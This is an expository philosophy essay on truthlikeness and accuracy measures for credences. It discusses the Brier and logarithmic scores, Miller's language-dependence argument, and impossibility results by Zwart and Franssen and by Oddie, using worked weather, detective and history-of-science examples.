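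When we find out that a hypothesis is false, whether we should stop using it as an approximation depends on where the remaining credence lies. If the only alternative to "hot, rainy and windy" were "cold, dry and still", refuting the first hypothesis would show that it was wrong about everything. The statistician Gelman (2005) similarly says that all the models he has considered are false, so for him the purpose of falsifying one is to learn in what ways it is false.

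### Elimination experiments

If we score the credences themselves, refuting a false hypothesis can seem to make them less accurate. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn 2018) discusses an objection that Don Fallis and Peter Lewis raised against the Brier score in 2016. Suppose an inquirer has credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in three hypotheses, $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$, and $H_1$ is true. An experiment then rules out $H_3$ without favoring either of the other two. Conditionalization gives credences of 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

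| Hypothesis | Credence before | Brier penalty before | Credence after | Brier penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ (true) | 1/4 | 0.563 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| $H_2$ | 1/2 | 0.250 | 2/3 | 0.444 |
| $H_3$ | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.875 | | 0.889 |

The inquirer is now more confident of the truth and has discarded a falsehood, yet the total penalty has gone up. The increase comes from $H_2$, because squaring the errors makes a large credence in one falsehood add more to the penalty than the same total credence split between two. Inconclusive evidence can also raise the penalty. A likelihood ratio of 10 against $H_3$ raises it slightly, to 0.876.

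A natural reply is that the inquirer was unlucky. If $H_2$ had been true, the penalty would have fallen from 0.375 to 0.222. Once $H_3$ is ruled out, the inquirer thinks $H_2$ twice as likely as $H_1$, and so expects to have gained by conditionalizing. Dunn and the critics agree that this doesn't settle whether someone who knew that $H_1$ was true should say that the inquirer's credences had become more accurate.

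Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, give an example in which ruling out a false hypothesis makes credences less accurate by the Brier score. Tom committed a murder, but a detective thinks Dick and Harry are each three times as likely as Tom to have done it. Evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, and the detective's Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13. Suppose instead that there are ten innocent suspects, each three times as credible as Tom, and the detective clears them one by one. The penalty starts at 1.03 and rises each time a suspect is cleared, reaching 1.05 when five innocent suspects are left and 1.13 when one is left, until the detective clears the last one and it drops to 0.

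Lewis and Fallis conclude that an acceptable measure must count every such elimination as a gain. The logarithmic score does so if we apply it only to the credence in the true complete answer, since that credence always rises. But then it can't support the accuracy argument for obeying the probability axioms, because someone who was certain of all three suspects' guilt would get a perfect score. If we apply it to every proposition instead, an elimination can again count as a loss. When the credences go from 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0, the penalty for the three hypotheses rises from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis found no measure in the literature that passes their test and also supports the arguments for both probabilism and conditionalization.

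### Ruling out a mostly true falsehood

Dunn denies that eliminating a falsehood always makes credences more accurate, because the falsehood may be mostly true. In a weather version of Dunn's counterexample, tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, but a forecaster strongly expects it to be cold, rainy and windy, and then learns that it will be hot.

| Possibility | Errors | Credence before | Credence after |
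|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (true) | 0 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The forecaster's credence in heat rises from 0.2 to 1, but the credences in rain and in wind both fall from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the credence moves from a possibility with one error to a possibility with two, so its average distance from the truth grows from 1.19 to 1.93. The forecaster has learned something true, that it will be hot, but has become less accurate about rain and wind. The logarithmic score for the true complete answer still improves, from 5.7 to 4.1, because the forecaster now considers that answer five times as likely as before.

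The Brier score for the complete answers gets worse, from 1.67 to 1.87, which seems right, but Dunn shows that this is partly an accident. Suppose the weather turns out hot, rainy and still instead. The score changes by exactly the same amount, although the forecaster has now gone from being mostly wrong about two traits to being mostly wrong about one. A score that looks only at complete answers doesn't take into account which of them resemble each other. (Dunn's own proposal is to give extra weight to chosen propositions, such as the separate traits.)

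Lewis and Fallis accept that closeness to the truth can outweigh accuracy in such cases, but say that their principle is only about accuracy. They think it should apply where closeness makes no difference, as with the three suspects, since Dick is no nearer to being Tom than Harry is. Dunn rejects the principle there too, arguing that putting too much credence in one particular falsehood is itself a mistake, and that the detective who is 75 per cent sure that Dick did it makes this mistake.

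The two sides are closer than this suggests. Lewis and Fallis grant, at least for the sake of argument, that it is worse to concentrate credence on one falsehood if credence in the truth stays the same. They also weaken their principle so that eliminating a falsehood need not be a gain for someone who gives the truth no credence. The two sides still disagree about how much extra credence in the truth makes up for a given amount of concentration.

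One of their examples suggests that the Brier score is too demanding. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, dry and still. A forecaster has a credence of 1/2 in "hot, rainy and still" and 1/6 in each of "hot, dry and still", "hot, dry and windy" and "hot, rainy and windy". Learning that there will be no wind raises the credence in "hot, rainy and still" to 3/4 and the credence in the truth to 1/4. The average distance from the truth, weighted by credence, falls from 1 to 0.75. Yet the Brier penalty rises from 1 to 1.125 if we score the complete answers, and from 0.556 to 0.563 if we score only the credences in heat, rain and wind. The forecaster has ruled out falsehoods, become more confident of the truth and moved closer to it on average, so only the concentration of credence can explain the worse score.

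### Ratios, differences and the history of science

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, defends the Brier score by questioning how we compare changes in credence. Plausibly, evidence improves our credences if it raises our credence in the truth at least as much as in any falsehood. When the detective clears Harry, the credences in Tom and in Dick both rise by the same ratio, 7/4. But the credence in Tom rises by only 0.11, from 0.14 to 0.25, while the credence in Dick rises by 0.32, from 0.43 to 0.75. If we compare differences instead of ratios, the evidence favoured the false hypothesis, Dick, and we shouldn't expect an improvement. Park proves that the Brier score always respects the difference version of the principle.

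Park also offers a case against ratios. Someone has drawn a card, and you hold a lottery ticket that counts only if the card is a heart. In fact the card is a heart and your ticket wins. You then learn that the card isn't black. If the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, your credence in the truth doubles from 0.0025 to 0.005, but so does your credence that the card is a diamond, from 0.25 to 0.5. Park doubts that this is clearly an improvement, and the Brier penalty in fact rises from 1.37 to 1.49. If the ticket instead had an even chance of winning, the penalty would fall from 1.09 to 0.88.

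The example shows that the Brier score fits one intuition about improvement, but differences are an odd measure of what the evidence contributes. Learning that the card isn't black has no bearing on whether it is a heart or a diamond, or on whether the ticket wins. The credence in a diamond rises a hundred times as much only because it started a hundred times as large. Ratios separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the earlier credences, at least when the evidence only rules something out.

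In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) apply the dispute to the history of science, where they think such eliminations are common. They consider five episodes, each with a true hypothesis, a false one that survived and a false one that the evidence ruled out. William Harvey showed that the liver doesn't continuously produce the body's blood. Michelson and Morley ruled out a stationary ether through which the earth moves, leaving the false idea that the earth drags the ether along and the truth that there is no ether. Foucault ruled out Newton's particles of light in favour of Huygens's waves, although light consists of photons. Semmelweis ruled out bad air as the cause of childbed fever in favour of particles from corpses, although the cause is microbes. Later studies ruled out the MMR vaccine as a cause of autism, but not the false hypothesis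 that the causes are entirely genetic. For each episode, they estimate the credences of a well-informed scientist of the time.

| Episode | Credence in the truth | In the surviving falsehood | In the eliminated falsehood | Brier penalty before | Brier penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Michelson and Morley | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
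| Foucault | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 1.81 |
| Semmelweis | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| Vaccine studies | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.555 | 0.554 |

Lewis and colleagues count the last four cases as clear progress that the Brier score treats as decline, but in the vaccine case the penalty actually falls slightly. They report a rise to 0.562 because they rounded the final credences to 0.47 and 0.53 before squaring. The mistake matters because they use this case to show that the problem can arise without anyone becoming nearly certain of a falsehood. Changing the initial credences to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 repairs the example. The penalty then rises from 0.665 to 0.670, and the highest final credence in a falsehood is 0.58.

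Closeness to the truth explains why Semmelweis's result was progress. The idea that particles from corpses caused the disease was false, but it correctly implied that doctors were carrying the disease on their hands. Scientists who accepted the evidence became sure of this without becoming less confident that microbes were responsible. If we score only their credences on these two points, the penalty drops from 1.63 to 0.98.

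The same method doesn't help with Foucault's result. Light comes in discrete units and also obeys a wave equation, so Newton's and Huygens's theories were each half right. Lewis and colleagues divide the small credence left over from these two theories equally between the truth and "neither". Foucault's result then leaves the average distance from the truth at exactly 1 and raises the credence in the truth from 0.02 to 0.025. But the penalty for the credences about whether light comes in discrete units and whether it obeys a wave equation rises from 0.66 to 0.95.

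The score is less obviously wrong here than Lewis and colleagues suggest. On their own figures, the scientist's credence that light comes in discrete units falls from 0.22 to 0.025. Foucault's experiment ruled out a false theory, but it also left a scientist who reasoned correctly from it almost certain that light does not come in discrete units, which is false.

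## Do the rankings survive a change of description or of measure?

If tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, the prediction "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three. But these counts depend on describing the weather by temperature, rain and wind. In 1974 David Miller invented two other weather words. A day is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Together with "hot", these words distinguish the same eight possibilities as "hot", "rainy" and "windy".

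| Possibility | In Miller's words | Errors in the usual words | Errors in Miller's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (true) | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 | 1 |
| hot, dry, still | hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 | 3 |
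| cold, rainy, still | cold, not minnesotan, arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 3 | 1 |

"Cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" swap positions in the ranking. Someone who is right about the rain but wrong about the temperature is also wrong about whether the day is minnesotan, while someone who is wrong about both is right about whether it is minnesotan.

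Logic gives us no reason to prefer our vocabulary to Miller's, because the definitions have the same form in both directions. To us, "minnesotan" seems an artificial compound of two simpler ideas. But a person who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan", and would find our words just as artificial.

The distances of incomplete answers change too. On the average measure, the true statement "it will rain" is at distance 1 in the usual words but 1.5 in Miller's, the same as the tautology. Schurz and Weingartner's relevant consequences have the same problem, because "cold, rainy and windy" has two true basic consequences in the usual words and none in Miller's.

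Popper's definition and the symmetric difference are immune to redescription, since they depend only on which possibilities a statement leaves open. But this makes them treat all false complete answers alike, as any fully immune measure must. We can define three new yes-or-no features to fit any rearrangement of the eight possibilities, so for any two false complete answers, some redescription swaps them. *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen 2007) notes that no purely comparative definition straightforwardly avoids both Miller's objection and the child's play objection.

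### The same argument for numbers

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, applied the argument to numerical theories. An example in Fitelson (2011), *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, shows how it works. Let φ and ψ be the speeds of two objects, and define two new quantities:

$$\alpha = \psi - 2\varphi, \qquad \beta = 2\psi - 3\varphi.$$

Solving these equations for the speeds gives definitions of the same form, φ = β − 2α and ψ = 2β − 3α.

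| | φ | ψ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Theory 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth about both speeds, but Theory 1 is closer about both α and β. Theory 1 puts both speeds too high, and these errors cancel in β, since 2 × 0.225 − 3 × 0.15 = 0. Theory 2 is wrong only about φ, so it has no second error to offset the first, which is doubled in α and tripled in β.

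Even switching between two ordinary ways of measuring a single quantity can change which guess is closer to the truth. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h, and one person guesses 40 and another 85. In km/h, the guess of 40 is closer, with an error of 20 instead of 25. In minutes per kilometre, the truth is 1 and the guesses are 1.5 and about 0.71, so the guess of 85 km/h is closer.

Fitelson extends the argument to the accuracy of credences. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in rain and 1/4 in no rain. Credences of 5/8 and 3/8 have a lower Brier penalty whatever the weather, and Joyce uses this as an argument against the original pair. Fitelson replaces each pair of numbers with a new one. The sum stays the same, but the new difference is the old sum divided by eight times the old difference. The original credences become 9/16 and 3/16, and the improved ones become 3/4 and 1/4. If we redescribe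 the truth values in the same way, the original credences have the lower penalty whatever the weather.

| Credences | Usual penalty if it rains | Usual penalty if dry | New penalty if it rains | New penalty if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.313 | 0.813 | 0.063 | 0.156 |
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.070 | 0.195 |

This redescription is much odder than Miller's. It breaks down for anyone who has equal credences in rain and no rain, because it then requires dividing by zero. Joyce could also deny that we may translate estimates this way. If a square is equally likely to have sides of 1 metre or 3 metres, the best estimate of their length is 2 metres, but the best estimate of the area is 5 square metres, not 4. However, this reply treats an estimate as a probability-weighted average, and Fitelson points out that Joyce rejects that view because it would assume some of the probabilistic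 structure that the argument is supposed to establish.

### Are some properties more natural?

A realist can answer Miller by saying that some properties are real features of the world and others are products of our definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong held that science must discover which are which, and that our best guess is the properties that are basic in our most fundamental physics. If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" name genuine properties and "minnesotan" doesn't, we should count errors in the usual words. We would have to learn this from science rather than logic, just as we did with what atoms are made of.

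By Armstrong's standard, though, the usual words don't do well, because fundamental physics uses neither "rainy" nor "minnesotan". We could take the basic properties from less fundamental sciences instead, but these may offer several equally good sets. For example, speed and minutes per kilometre are both sensible quantities, but which of two guesses is closer to the truth can depend on which quantity we use.

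The reply also makes truthlikeness harder to estimate. Suppose we learn only that it will rain, and want to compare "cold, rainy and windy" with "cold, dry and windy". In the usual vocabulary, the rainy hypothesis is certain to be closer to the truth by one error, because the two agree about everything else. In Miller's vocabulary, they differ only over whether the day is minnesotan. The dry hypothesis implies that it is, and a rainy day is minnesotan if and only if it is hot. So the dry hypothesis is closer if the day is hot, and the rainy one if it is cold. If we don't know which vocabulary matches the real properties, learning that it will rain doesn't settle which hypothesis is closer.

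### Do the two vocabularies say the same thing?

Tichý denied that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" express the same proposition, as Miller's argument seems to require. As Raclavský explains in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Tichý took a possible world to be an assignment of true or false to each basic feature. Languages with different basic features therefore have different possible worlds, and no sentence of one translates into the other. If we instead add "minnesotan" to our own language as an abbreviation, we should replace it with its definition before counting errors. Either way, each proposition has only one distance from the truth.

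Oddie defends this view with a proof. In the usual space, "hot, rainy and windy" is next to "cold, rainy and windy", because they differ in one feature. In Miller's space, the supposed translations of these sentences are at opposite corners. If both translations were correct, the same two possibilities would be both neighbours and not neighbours, so at least one translation is wrong.

The proof works only if being neighbours is part of what makes the possibilities what they are. Otherwise, two possibilities can be neighbours in one ordering but not in another without contradiction, just as two people can be next to each other in alphabetical order but not in order of height. A critic can also object that the wind and rain would be the same whichever words we used. Raclavský accepts this and says the difference lies in the meanings of the sentences. He takes meanings to be structured procedures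 for picking out propositions, so two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still differ in meaning.

Kit Fine supports a similar reply from a different starting point, the theory of truthmakers (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026). Either the fact that it is rainy or the fact that it is windy can make "it's rainy or windy" true, so the sentence doesn't need a single rainy-or-windy fact. On this approach, sentences differ in content if different facts would make them true. "The day is minnesotan" has two possible truthmakers if "minnesotan" is short for "hot and rainy, or cold and dry", but only one, the fact that the day is minnesotan, if the word is basic. This gives us a reason to distinguish such sentences without treating possible worlds as built out of words. But we still have to decide which facts are basic, and that returns us to the question about natural properties.

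Denying translation also makes theories harder to compare. Suppose two teams study the same hot, rainy, windy weather. One concludes that it is cold, rainy and windy, and the other that it is cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan. The first team is close to its truth and the second is as far as possible from its own, although both would prepare for the same weather. We can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic. If these formulations express different propositions, it is unclear how to say that the theory, rather than one version of it, is close to the truth. Comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's is harder still, because their concepts of mass differ, and realists wanted truthlikeness largely for such comparisons.

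### Closeness for a purpose

A more modest reply is that similarity always depends on which respects we care about. Zwart and Franssen think Miller's argument shows only that likeness is relative, not that it is meaningless. Popper suggested, after his definition failed, that the problem might require "a relativization to problems". If a grower's crop does well in hot, wet weather and in cold, dry weather but fails otherwise, then mistaking a minnesotan day for a non-minnesotan one is a serious error for that grower, while mistaking rain for dry weather may not be.

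Zwart and Franssen give an example with more ordinary properties. A classroom contains 21 students, all female. "There are 20 students" is closer to the truth than "there are 19". But if we add "and they are all male" to the first statement and "and they are all female" to the second, many people will judge the second closer. How much an error about sex should count compared with an error of one student depends on why we are asking.

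Miller's redescription changes which of two theories counts as closer to the truth, and we need that order to say that one theory improved on another. Raclavský compares changing vocabularies with changing from metres to yards, and thinks it absurd to demand that the numbers stay the same. This comparison is too generous to the likeness approach, because switching to yards changes the numbers but keeps lengths in the same order.

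On the relative view, once we have fixed a question and decided how much each feature matters, it is still a matter of fact which answer is closer to the truth. Scientists who disagree about a theory often agree about which quantities it ought to predict, so they can compare theories without deciding which vocabulary is best. But on this view they can't say that science as a whole has moved closer to the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Realists who want to say that need some vocabularies to be better than others.

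### Spreading credence over frameworks

If some vocabularies are better but we don't know which, we can have credences about them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests weighting the distances that different frameworks give by the probability that each framework describes the real properties. Written out, the expected distance of a hypothesis A is

$$\sum_F P(F) \sum_i P(C_i \mid F)\, d_F(A, C_i),$$

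where $F$ ranges over frameworks, $C_i$ over the complete answers, and $d_F$ is distance according to framework $F$.

We can estimate truthlikeness without being certain which framework is right. Suppose we have learned that it will rain, our credence that it will be hot is 0.8, and our credence is *q* in the usual framework and 1 − *q* in Miller's. In the usual framework, "cold, rainy and windy" is one error closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy". In Miller's, it is one error closer if the day is cold and one error further if it is hot, so we expect it to be 0.6 errors further. Overall, we expect the rainy hypothesis to be closer by *q* − 0.6(1 − *q*) errors, which is positive if *q* is more than 0.375.

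But we do need evidence about which framework is correct. There are 840 ways to arrange the eight possibilities as the corners of a cube, each with its own distances. If we gave them all equal credence, every false complete answer would have an expected distance of 12/7, or about 1.71, from "hot, rainy and windy", even if we knew that this was the truth. The tautology's expected distance would be 1.5. Ignorance about frameworks would therefore bring back two faults of Popper's definition, since no false complete answer would be closer to the truth than another, or closer than the tautology.

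The encyclopedia suggests that causal relations might be evidence for one framework over another. If heat and rain have separate effects, but nothing depends on whether a day is minnesotan except through its heat and rain, the usual words seem to be favoured. Checking this requires a richer language than the weather vocabulary, and critics can ask which framework we should use to describe the causes.

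Statistical independence might be another sign that properties are basic. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days, hot or cold. Then 80 per cent of hot days are minnesotan but only 20 per cent of cold days are, so heat is independent of rain but not of being minnesotan. But in a place where it rains on 90 per cent of hot days and 10 per cent of cold ones, 90 per cent of both hot and cold days are minnesotan, and independence favours Miller's word. Most people would look for what makes hot days there rainy before deciding that "minnesotan" names a basic property, so independence is weak evidence at best.

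Measurement can rule out some redescriptions. Scorzato (2014), in *On the Role of Simplicity in Science*, answers a similar objection, that any theory becomes simple in a suitably chosen language. Scorzato finds that the concepts that would make a theory of a chaotic billiard extremely simple are provably impossible to measure. Requiring concepts to be measurable might similarly exclude some ways of reversing a truthlikeness ranking. It would not exclude Miller's, since anyone with a thermometer and a rain gauge can tell whether a day is minnesotan.

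### From possibilities to statements

Even if everyone agreed on the distances between possibilities, they could still disagree about how close incomplete answers are to the truth. Schurz and Weingartner consider this the main defect of the likeness approach. They say that our intuitions leave the choice of rule "underdetermined" and that nothing objective settles it. The different results that min-max, the average and min-sum gave earlier support their view.

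Oddie's response is to look for principles that allow only one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* gives three:

- If all the possibilities a statement leaves open are equally far from the truth, the statement is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing one of these possibilities with another that is at least as close never takes the statement further from the truth.
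- The size of the change depends at most on how far the old and new possibilities are from the truth and on how many possibilities the statement leaves open.

Averaging is the only rule that satisfies all three (with weights, if some possibilities count for more than others). We can see why for false statements in a large enough space. Suppose a statement leaves open *n* possibilities, all at distance *a*, and we replace them one at a time with possibilities at distance *b*. The total change is *b* − *a*, and each of the *n* replacements must contribute equally, so each contributes (*b* − *a*)/*n*, just as it would in an average.

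Min-sum violates the principle about equal distances, because it penalises falsehoods that leave more possibilities open. Min-sum and min-max both violate the principle about the size of the change, because a replacement has a larger effect on them if it involves the nearest possibility (or, for min-max, the farthest). A defender of min-sum can accept this second violation, because if we care whether a statement is nearly true, it makes sense that replacing its nearest possibility should matter more. So Oddie has shown what someone must reject to reject averaging, but not that rejecting it is unreasonable.

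### Can we combine content and likeness?

Averaging conflicts with the Popperian view that a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth. *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude* (Oddie 2013) proves that the three approaches are compatible "but only just", and only with unacceptable consequences. Any account that combines Oddie's strong likeness principles with the demands of the content or consequence approach makes truthlikeness trivial, as Popper's definition did.

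The conflict with content appears when we remove any one false possibility from the tautology. The result is a stronger truth, so if stronger truths are closer, its average distance must be lower, and the removed possibility must have been further away than average. This holds for every false possibility, so every false statement must be further from the truth than the tautology. The weather cube avoids this only because removing "hot, rainy and still" from the tautology raises the average distance from 1.5 to 1.57. Oddie adds that if we keep the content principle and drop the strong likeness principles, underdetermination returns.

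Zwart and Franssen had reached a more pessimistic conclusion by treating content and likeness as two voters. Their content order ranks one statement at least as high as a second if the second leaves open every false possibility that the first does. Their likeness order, which follows Hilpinen, ranks statements by the best and worst possibilities they leave open. The two orders largely agree about true statements but often conflict about false ones.

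| Statement | Rank by content | Rank by likeness |
|---|---|---|
| cold, dry and still | 1 | 3 |
| the truth, or else cold and dry | 2 | 1 |
| cold | 3 | 2 |

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions all at once. Zwart and Franssen adapt three of these conditions to combining a ranking by content with a ranking by likeness. If both rankings order two statements the same way, the combined ranking must do so too. The combined ranking of two statements must depend only on how the content and likeness rankings order those two. Finally, neither ranking may be a dictator, meaning that the combined ranking always follows it when it places one statement strictly above another.

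We cannot declare a tie whenever the orders conflict. In the table, "cold, dry and still" would then tie with both of the other statements, so those two would have to tie with each other. But content and likeness both rank "the truth, or else cold and dry" above "cold". We must therefore follow one order when they conflict, and the second condition requires us to follow the same one every time. Zwart and Franssen go through the remaining cases, in which one order ranks two statements equally, and show that one order always ends up as the dictator.

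The second condition, which they call "unassailable", is the easiest to doubt. It lets us consider only which of two statements is closer, not how much closer. Min-sum does take the size of the difference into account. With equal weights, it ranks "cold" (0.50) ahead of "cold, dry and still" (0.63), as likeness does, but ranks "cold and dry" (0.54) ahead of "anything but the truth" (0.67), as content does. This breaks the condition, but it isn't obviously unfair.

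Zwart and Franssen reply that whenever the weights make min-sum treat such conflicts consistently, content is the dictator. On the cube, that requires giving the sum more than twelve times the weight of the minimum. With those weights, "cold, dry and still" ranks above "cold", and the child's play objection applies again. In *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness*, Niiniluoto accepts that his measure can give either kind of ordering. With weights of 2/3 for the minimum and 1/3 for the sum, the worst statement is "cold, dry and still", as likeness theorists would expect. If we swap the weights, it is "anything but the truth", as content theorists would expect.

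Oddie objects that Zwart and Franssen's definitions are too narrow, since they exclude Popper's definition from the content approach and Tichý's average from the likeness approach. Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds*, reply that the conflict comes from representing theories as sets of possibilities. If we instead represent theories as conjunctions of parts, Schurz and Weingartner's numerical likeness measure agrees with their comparative content definition whenever that definition ranks two theories. This avoids the theorem but not Miller's objection, because his redescription changes what the parts are.

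### What the measures agree on

Philosophers call a result measure-sensitive if it holds on some reasonable measures but not on others. We have already seen this with distances between probability distributions. Gustavo Cevolani has studied how far it affects truthlikeness in general, and with Festa, in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, compares the approaches on four principles:

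1. One falsehood can be closer to the truth than another.
2. A falsehood can be closer than some truth.
3. A stronger truth is always closer than a weaker one that it implies.
4. A stronger falsehood can be further from the truth than a weaker one that it implies.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference, by size | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Min-max | yes | yes | no | yes |
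| Average, partial consequences | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Min-sum (weights 2/3 and 1/3) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weighted relevant consequences | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hilpinen's comparative definition violates the second principle, so the first is the only one that every current approach satisfies. Min-sum and weighted relevant consequences both satisfy all four, so the principles give no reason to prefer one to the other. Satisfying all four is an advantage only for someone who already accepts the third.

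The rankings agree more about particular cases. The whole truth ranks first on every measure and in every vocabulary. Weakening a falsehood just enough to make it true, as when "hot, rainy and still" becomes "hot and rainy", also brings it closer to the truth on Popper's definition and on each of the distance measures. This also holds in Miller's vocabulary, because the change only adds the actual possibility, which is at distance 0 in any vocabulary.

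Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's definition as a structural criterion of this kind, not as a full account of closeness. Even this limited claim may be too strong, because Popper's definition always ranks stronger truths above weaker ones and the average measure doesn't.

If we hold the vocabulary fixed, all the measures in the table also rank "hot and rainy" above "hot", and "hot" above the tautology. All except the symmetric difference rank "hot, rainy and still" above "cold, dry and still". Distance measures give this ranking however much weight we give to each feature, because "cold, dry and still" contains the only error in "hot, rainy and still" and two more.

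Numbers on a single scale allow similar comparisons. If the true number of planets is eight, "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion" on any scale that keeps the numbers in order, because nine lies between eight and nine billion. But "seven" and "nine" are equally close only if we measure by differences. If we measure by ratios, "nine" is slightly closer.

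## Can a proper score reward nearness to the truth?

If two people are each certain of a false answer, the one whose answer is nearer the truth should get the better score. Joyce replied, in discussing Kepler and Copernicus, that this will usually happen by itself if we score everything a person believes. Oddie tests the reply on the question of whether tomorrow will be hot and whether it will rain. Suppose it will be hot and rainy. One forecaster is certain that it will be hot and dry, and another that it will be cold and dry. We score their credences in all fifteen answers, complete and incomplete, weighting each equally.

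The forecasters tie. Someone who is certain of "hot and dry" is wrong about an answer exactly when it leaves open either "hot and dry" or the truth, but not both. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such answers, because each leaves open one of those two possibilities and may or may not leave open each of the other two. The count is the same for "cold and dry" or any other false complete answer. Each forecaster is therefore completely wrong about eight answers and completely right about seven, for an average penalty of 8/15. Counting true and false consequences on the weather cube produced the same tie.

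A third forecaster, who spreads credence evenly over the three false complete answers, scores better than the other two. This forecaster is completely wrong about two answers, off by 2/3 on six and off by 1/3 on another six, so the average Brier penalty is 16/45, or about 0.36, compared with 0.53 for each of the others. But the three false answers are at an average distance of 4/3 from the truth, while "hot and dry" is at distance 1.

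Joyce, and Greaves and Wallace, suggested that a score might give some answers more weight than others. If we score only the credences in "hot", "rainy" and their negations, certainty in "hot and dry" gets an average penalty of 1/2 and certainty in "cold and dry" gets 1, which is the right order. But the even spread gets a Brier penalty of 0.44, so it still beats certainty in "hot and dry". Oddie's theorem shows that no choice of weights removes every result of this sort.

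### Oddie's theorem

The theorem concerns the principle of Weak Proximity. According to this principle, a person never becomes less accurate by moving all their credence to the possibility nearest to the truth among those to which they already give some credence. Oddie bases it on the similar principle that a proposition is never closer to the truth than the closest complete answer it leaves open. Every measure of truthlikeness that he reviews satisfies this second principle.

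Oddie makes four assumptions about the score:

- The penalty for a credence in a single answer grows as the credence moves away from the truth value, from 0 when it is exactly right to 1 when it is as wrong as possible.
- A credence of *p* in a truth gets the same penalty as a credence of 1 − *p* in a falsehood.
- The total penalty is a weighted sum of these single penalties. No weight is negative, and the tautology doesn't have all the weight.
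- The penalty for single credences is proper.

Let *i* be the penalty for a credence of 1/2, which is the same whether the answer is true or false. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in an answer expects a penalty of *i* if they keep that credence. They expect a penalty of 1/2 if they switch to certainty, because by their current credence the penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A strictly proper score must therefore make *i* less than 1/2, and Oddie shows that a weakly proper one must too. The Brier score makes *i* 1/4, while absolute error, which isn't proper, makes it 1/2.

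Suppose first that the weights don't depend on the actual weather. Oddie requires equal weights for answers that occupy the same kind of position among the possibilities, such as "hot" and "dry", which each leave open two neighbouring corners of the square. The table gives the total penalty on each group of answers, before weighting, when the truth is "hot and rainy". It leaves out the tautology, whose penalty is always zero.

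| Group of answers | Certain of hot and dry | Half on hot and dry, half on cold and rainy | Half on hot and dry, half on cold and dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four complete answers | 2 | 1 + 2*i* | 1 + 2*i* |
| hot, cold, rainy, dry | 2 | 4*i* | 2 + 2*i* |
| "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation | 2 | 2 | 2*i* |
| negations of the complete answers | 2 | 1 + 2*i* | 1 + 2*i* |

"Hot and dry" is as near to the truth as any other possibility in either spread, so Weak Proximity requires certainty in it to score at least as well as both spreads. Because *i* is less than 1/2, the spread over "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" has a smaller penalty than certainty in every row but the third, where they tie. So Weak Proximity can hold only if we put all the weight on the third row. But in that row the spread over "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" has a penalty of 2*i*, which is less than the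 penalty of 2 for certainty, so Weak Proximity fails.

We might instead let the weights depend on what the truth is. Oddie then requires answers that are equally near the truth to have equal weight, and nearer answers to have more. Certainty in "hot and dry" and the spread over "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" get different penalties on only eight answers, which form four pairs that are equally near the truth: "hot and dry" with "cold and rainy", "hot" with "rainy", "dry" with "cold", and "not both hot and dry" with "not both cold and rainy". In each pair, certainty in "hot and dry" is completely wrong about one answer and right about the other, for a total penalty of 1, while the spread gets 2*i*. So Weak Proximity holds only if all eight weights are zero. But "hot" is nearer the truth than "dry" and must have more weight, so they can't both be zero.

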